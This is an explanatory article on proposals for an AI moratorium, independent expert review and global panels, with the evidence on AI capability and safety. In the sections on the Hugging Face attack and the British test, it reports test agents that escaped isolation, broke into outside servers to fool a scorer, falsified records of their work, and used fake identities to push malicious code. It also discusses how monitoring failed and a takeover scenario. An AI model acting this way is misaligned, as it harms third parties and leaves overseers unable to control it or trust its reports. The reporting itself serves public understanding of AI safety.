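# Proposals for a Moratorium, Independent Expert Committees and Globally Representative Panels on AI

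## The three proposals and where they came from

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a growing number of people inside the AI industry have argued that companies are developing artificial intelligence faster than anyone can make it safe. Their letters and statements repeatedly propose three remedies. The first is a moratorium, under which governments would temporarily stop the most advanced work. The second is an independent expert committee, whose members would be outside the developers' control and would judge whether a system is safe. The third is a global panel, whose members would come from all the world's regions and represent the people affected by AI.

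A moratorium provides time, but it doesn't show whether a system is dangerous, so independent experts have to examine it. Even experts who estimate a risk well have no special standing to decide how much of it everyone else should bear, so a globally representative panel would provide the consent of those affected. That consent means little once a system is already in use around the world, which is another reason for a moratorium. All three proposals assume that AI systems are, or soon will be, too powerful for their makers alone to decide about. Some critics have from the start attacked this view as sensational.

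### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It gains its abilities through training rather than hand-written instructions. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are initially random. They feed it text from websites, books and computer code, split into short pieces called tokens. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer and successful solutions to tasks such as programming.

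Engineers find out what a finished model can do largely by testing it, which is why early campaigners spoke of "experiments". Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the engineers do not know what capabilities or risks the next generation of models will have, only that both will be greater.

The total arithmetic in a training run is its training compute, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is

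C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter to produce the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² / 10⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand specialised chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about five weeks over it, and frontier models need far more. Few companies can afford such runs, and the chips are bulky and hungry for electricity. That makes compute attractive to regulators, who can write a rule that applies only above a certain amount, a compute threshold.

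### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, proposes all three remedies, some in more detail than others. The institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. About a week before the letter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, then its most capable model. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign.

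The central demand of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

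The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" does not say how to measure power, a problem the institute addressed in its FAQs. It suggested using training compute as a proxy, so that a pause would cover training runs above some threshold. But it did not specify the threshold, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train GPT-4.

During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which "independent outside experts" would audit and oversee. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the institute responded in the letter, "That point is now." Systems that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. The precedent cited in the letter's footnote, an OECD principle against "unreasonable safety risk", is much weaker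 because a risk can be real and still reasonable. The institute did not specify who would choose the experts or whether they could forbid anything.

The letter gave the least space to consent. It asked, among other things, whether to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether to build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and looked instead to ordinary government, in the form of policymakers and new regulatory authorities. It gave no separate role to people in countries without a leading laboratory. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, came closer to the idea of a global panel six months later, when he asked that every concerned party have a seat at Britain's coming AI summit, with no "second-tier" participants.

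Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both later won Nobel Prizes. The text leaked before its release date, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks. Its list of prominent signatories included three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. It did not include the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies best placed to train something larger than GPT-4.

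No leading laboratory adopted the pause, and no government imposed a moratorium in its place. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). By then Musk had announced his own AI company. A year after the letter, Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

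Whether that counts as failure depends on what the letter was for. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down, without being branded scaremongers. The letter did much better by that test. Tegmark pointed to the US Senate hearings that followed, though he is not a neutral judge, and GPT-4 itself was alarming enough to prompt some of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, was less pleased. He complained six months later that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws.

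By then the institute had moved on to more specific demands. It wanted governments to register large accumulations of computing hardware, set up rigorous audits, and license the deployment of powerful systems only after developers had proved them safe. The FAQs had acknowledged in the first week that the letter's governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the minimum pause could have ended with most of this work unfinished.

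### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's next major appeal set no time limit and concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks, but the institute's press release uses the lower bar of "most" tasks. The term became more confusing in September 2026, when the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, regardless of capability, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

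Many researchers expect that superintelligence, if it arrives, will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and these do the next round of research better and faster. So far, the speed of human researchers has limited the pace. As that limit weakens, there may be less time to examine each generation of systems before the next one arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, and gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down.

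The Statement, which the institute launched in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban could be lifted only with both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". This combines the three jobs in one rule, with the ban holding the technology back until scientists judge it safe and the public agrees.

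The rule prohibits less than the 2023 letter would have, but it could last much longer. A company could go on training models larger than GPT-4, so long as it was not developing superintelligence. But the ban would not expire after six months, and if scientists never agreed, it would never end. The Statement does not name a government or treaty body to impose the ban, or anyone to certify a consensus, though the United Nations now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI that might at least describe one. It also does not specify which public must agree. The institute released a poll with the Statement in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll covered only the United States. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, gave the idea of public agreement a more definite form by proposing a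 citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and answers neither to the laboratories nor to national governments.

The signatories were more varied than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The AI Safety Newsletter reported an early total of more than 50,000. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

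### Pause, moratorium, prohibition and pacing

Writers use these words loosely. Fortune described the 2023 letter as a call for a "six-month moratorium", although its signatories had asked first for a voluntary pause and wanted a moratorium only as a fallback. The differences matter because people who support one of these measures often reject another.

A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development, whether companies choose it or governments impose it. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose or agree on among themselves, either for a set time or until some condition, called the exit condition, is met. A prohibition forbids the activity outright and needs no end date, but the one in the Statement has two exit conditions, so it works much like a moratorium of unlimited length. Russell, who signed the Statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the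 usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of its purpose, but the prohibition would affect a company that wants to build superintelligence next year in the same way as a ban or moratorium.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Leading AI companies endorsed pacing, not a pause, in 2026. That November, Amodei wrote in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that he still regards stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable.

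### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first global AI safety summit, where 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- March 2024: The European Parliament passes the EU AI Act, a comprehensive law on AI.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
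- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 28 July 2026: Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies ask Washington, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to help develop the tools for pacing.
- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI laboratories endorse slower development, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
- September 2026: Lawmakers in London and Washington introduce bills to prohibit superintelligence.
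- Late September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord on audits and internal controls, reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 30 November 2026: News of a training delay at Anthropic accompanies Amodei's second essay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

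## The shared premise that AI tools are exceptionally powerful

The premise that AI is too powerful for decisions about it to be left to its makers alone contains four claims: AI systems can already do very consequential things, their capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards around them, a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, and developers cannot reliably control what they build. People can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, someone might agree that AI can prove famous theorems but doubt that it will ever do much harm.

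In 2023 the campaigners relied heavily on the judgement of prominent people. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Hinton and more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). By December 2026 the available evidence also included test scores, proofs, a warning about encryption and two serious security incidents. This newer evidence supports some of the four claims much better than others.

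### What AI systems can already do

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which a five-point gain would take a little over four months. The index is useful mainly for comparing models, since nobody can tell from a score of 174 what a model could do to a bank or a power grid.

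On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with the company's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that if each whole number x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to n would never differ from the actual number by much more than √n. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By the next day independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several proof-checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently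 proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, pointed out that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had not held up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the proof bears directly on that danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his argument that the same methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. That covers proofs, which a proof-checker can accept or reject, and parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, but not choosing what to study or most of politics. People still had a large part in the autumn's discoveries. Human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

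Cryptography is one field where mathematical skill can quickly be put to powerful practical use. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong hint that encryption was not about to fail generally.

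Outsiders can't judge how serious the encryption weaknesses found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are, and the official accounts are hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' actions may be more informative. Both moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the amount of work involved suggests that they consider the flaws serious.

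### The charge of hype

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned in 2021 against mistaking language models for minds. Their paper called the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper, and the four objected within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future, for directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". Meanwhile, they said, companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few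 people. Mitchell called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The critics had a point about the systems of 2023, and one leading developer now partly agrees. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. But the hype objection has failed as a forecast. The critics put "human-competitive intelligence" in scare quotes, and three years later a model helped to prove the best-known open conjecture in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who promise to reconsider when AI does some dramatic thing and then name a different thing once it has.

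The rest of the 2023 reply doesn't depend on whether AI is weak. It argues that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and a builder has more to account for if the artifact is powerful. It calls for companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out. Its worry about concentrated power has become more pressing, since two companies and the officials they consult now know where some of the internet's encryption fails and almost nobody else does. AI's ability to prove theorems also doesn't help the workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs or the artists whose work companies took.

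A more cynical version of the objection is that developers exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound impressive or invites rules that suit them. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Such motives are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the companies, such as the Lean checks and parts of the record of the summer's security incidents.

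### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have a more durable objection, first set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects arrive as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it, and they contrast this with treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A normal technology in their sense can still be important, as electricity and the internet are.

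In the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." He held that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as recursive self-improvement. So the disagreement with people like Amodei is largely about whether such a discontinuity is near.

Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its own work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. That September, Narayanan replied that several separate steps lie between delegating tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion, and that each can fail to follow from the one before. Handing over a task does not automate the whole process around it, and automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. He cited the precedent of software, where AI wrote nearly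 all the code at many companies, yet they still needed human engineers and released software only moderately faster. He also described a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. If everybody works with similar models, their ideas may become more alike and make this worse.

He expects people to remain necessary for the tasks in between, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He welcomes this bottleneck because it leaves humans enough points at which to supervise. Control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. This view is much closer to the campaigners' position than the word "normal" suggests.

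The proofs of 2026 do little to weaken this view, because they demonstrate a capability, while the view concerns AI's effects on society. An AI model's ability to prove a conjecture doesn't by itself change how hospitals work. Slow diffusion is a good argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one against fears of accidents and attacks. An AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions on a computer, may break into a company that never chose to use it, and a flaw in encryption affects everyone who relies on that encryption, whether or not they have adopted AI. If AI companies are automating their own research, the most important adopters are also likely to be among the quickest.

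*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Dan Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. The late-2026 evidence on direction is strong, but Narayanan could still be right about speed and scale.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

The claim that capabilities are outrunning safeguards compares two rates, and only the growth of capabilities has anything like a measure. Epoch's index tracks it, and the evaluation group METR found that pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has told prospective investors in its share-offering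 documents that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the statement is a warning rather than a measurement.

Nobody publishes a comparable index of safeguards. The evidence that safeguards lag comes mostly from particular failures. Two in the summer of 2026 did more than any chart to persuade people in the industry of this.

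### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

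They could discuss them because some agents, stuck on such tasks, had exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared systems to leave each other messages and get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

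Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the flags, but from reading about the benchmark they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags, and the attack gained them nothing.

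METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack, although they realised it was outside their task. Some ran experiments that might help the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what the agent had done, all in small tests. Whenever agents explained their interest in such tampering, the aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

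METR and Redwood's investigation was limited. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had built for internal research only. They also did not assess whether the episode was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents involved in it would have done something worse.

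The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached internal credentials, one database and five customer datasets that seemed related to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei, a competitor with no obvious reason to play down the harm, called the economic damage minimal. California has nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

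Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. These dates make it hard to believe some people's view, noted by Fortune (2026), that the incident was a marketing stunt.

### The British test

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters for the test, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It also created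 fake identities to manipulate a developer into approving the code, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Here too the testers had set tasks without an apparent solution, in this case by misconfiguring them. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said this had pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. AISI also said the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. An impossible task explains why an agent looked for another route, but not why it tried to deceive a stranger. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

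### Control, and how bad a failure could be

Both incidents happened in tests that had reduced safeguards and included tasks the agents couldn't complete honestly. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use. OpenAI argues that it had the means to prevent them but had not applied them. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

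That is partly reassuring. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, and an attack is easier to detect when its details are already known. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp what this meant. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others. The word "reliably" matters in the claim about control because developers can control their models most of the time, but the summer showed that both they and a specialist government tester can fail to foresee when that control will break down.

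The claim about catastrophe has the least direct evidence. Amodei argues that a swarm of agents with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry and gives no calculation. Capabilities are fairly likely to grow as much as his scenario requires, but the assumption that misalignment stays at a similar level is less secure, because OpenAI and its rivals have since changed how they train and monitor models. Still, the agents in July attacked a third party's servers for the sake of a test score, so a much worse outcome would not require agents with ambitious goals.

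Irreversibility is easier to establish, because nobody can withdraw a mathematical weakness once it is public, and replacing the affected encryption around the world takes years. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the details secret, and everyone else is protected mainly by the discretion of these two companies and a government.

### Why great power does not settle what to do

Even if all four claims are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop the work, appoint a committee or consult the world. Some people conclude from the same facts that their own side should instead get powerful AI first. US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making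 similar discoveries. The newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists seven strategies for powerful AI, including suppressing rivals to secure American dominance and working with China to develop safe superintelligence.

The argument for racing to build powerful AI also depends on the premise that the winner will be able to control it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers cannot reliably control their systems. Someone who accepts that claim can still favour racing, but only if they think a rival's uncontrolled AI would be worse than their own.

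The case for a moratorium also depends on the premise that delay makes the outcome safer, which requires people to use the time well and enough rivals to stop too. The 2023 letter, which the philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also included a rule about the burden of proof, under which confidence in a system must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Under this rule, a system's power is a reason to wait. But the rule is a moral principle that no benchmark can confirm. Someone who thinks delay would lead to more deaths, because AI might cure diseases sooner, could put the burden on those who want to stop.

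An independent expert committee is useful only if outsiders can assess a system better, or at least more honestly, than its makers, and if somebody with authority acts on what they find. METR's work is encouraging on the first condition, since it learned a great deal in six days, although OpenAI decided what it could see. AISI's experience is a caution, because its staff are independent specialists and agents in their own test still attacked real people. Gebru and colleagues didn't want either "unelected tech leaders" or academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make these decisions.

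Of the three proposals, the global panel depends least on the premise that AI is exceptionally powerful. It is based on the principle that people who bear the consequences of a technology should have a say in it, and on the assumption that some body can represent them and be heard. Gebru and colleagues thought the talk of powerful minds was fantasy, but still wanted migrants, gig workers and artists to have a say because AI was already affecting their lives.

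## What a moratorium would stop, and when it would end

Supporters of a moratorium on AI development can disagree widely about its five terms: which activity stops, which people or states must stop it, what event triggers the halt, how long it lasts, and what condition ends it. The 2023 open letter gave a number only for the length, which was to be at least six months.

A moratorium's effect depends on which stage of AI development it halts. Companies buy chips, install them in data centres, research methods, train a model and then deploy it, and a halt at one stage lets the others continue. A ban on deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents behind it were running in an internal OpenAI test. A ban on training would leave existing models in use. A ban on making chips or building data centres would take effect slowly, because existing hardware would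 keep working. A ban on research would target the development of new methods, but governments would have to police what scientists study.

The main proposals would stop different things. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever a model from any one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on systems above a compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed combining such a cap with limits on chips and research (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty against training more powerful general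 models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would halt construction of AI data centers.

| Design | What stops | Who must stop | Trigger | Length | Exit condition and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Work on the failing model and similar ones; publication of related research | Developers that take part, or all frontier developers under a law | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Open | A safety threshold; developers, an auditor or a regulator |
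| Miotti | Development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; all human-level AI | States that join | The treaty enters into force | Open, with a yearly review | "Compelling evidence" of safety; a new international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that advances frontier AI | Ideally all states, led by the US and China | The agreement enters into force | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards; the US and China |
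| PauseAI | Training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 | All states | A treaty | Open | Guaranteed safety and democratic control; an international agency |
| Data-centre bill | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Anyone building in the US | The bill becomes law | Open | New federal laws; Congress |

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme begins by testing models for abilities such as manipulating people, finding flaws in software or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which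 could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause and involve more varied tests.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can enforce it. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, submit to a single auditor, or obey a law. Even under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor was the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. In 2023, their only candidate for auditor was ARC Evals, now called METR.

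A pause of this kind begins only after somebody has found a dangerous capability, which answers the complaint that campaigners want to stop an industry on speculation. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But this was easy to agree to because nobody has defined "sufficiently", and Alaga and Schuett left both the danger threshold and the meaning of a "similar" model for later research. They listed the discovery of software vulnerabilities as one dangerous capability, but the scheme lacks the definitions needed to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face should also have stopped work at Anthropic and Google.

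A deeper problem is timing, because a model has to exist, at least in part, before it can fail a test. Alaga and Schuett concede that by then the model might be too dangerous for a pause to be enough, and that some tests are themselves hazardous because the tester deliberately tries to bring out dangerous behaviour. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of others. They would rather stop early, using compute as a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is.

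### Caps on training compute

Under Miotti's draft, states would prohibit both civilian and military systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute was used to build them.

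Read literally, Miotti's ban would cover possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as new work. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The agreement they propose would let people keep using these models, since nobody could collect all the copies.

Miotti expected the threshold to fall over time, and the draft would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. An international agency would adjust the threshold and could eventually lift it, but the draft obliges states only to negotiate in good faith about creating such an agency.

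PauseAI asks for a similar treaty, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve training runs and deployments. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 until its safety could be guaranteed, which is a higher bar than compelling evidence. Companies have since trained more powerful models, so the rule would now limit new training to the level of early 2023.

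### The 2025 agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft has three tiers for new training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", states prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Developers may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. This limit is meant to stop developers from greatly improving existing powerful models. A technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above the Strict Threshold.

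These thresholds would have little effect if people could train in secret, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so secret training on a small cluster would be slow.

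The research restrictions are harder to accept, and could extend to new model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data if these advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. No inspector could measure that ability, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

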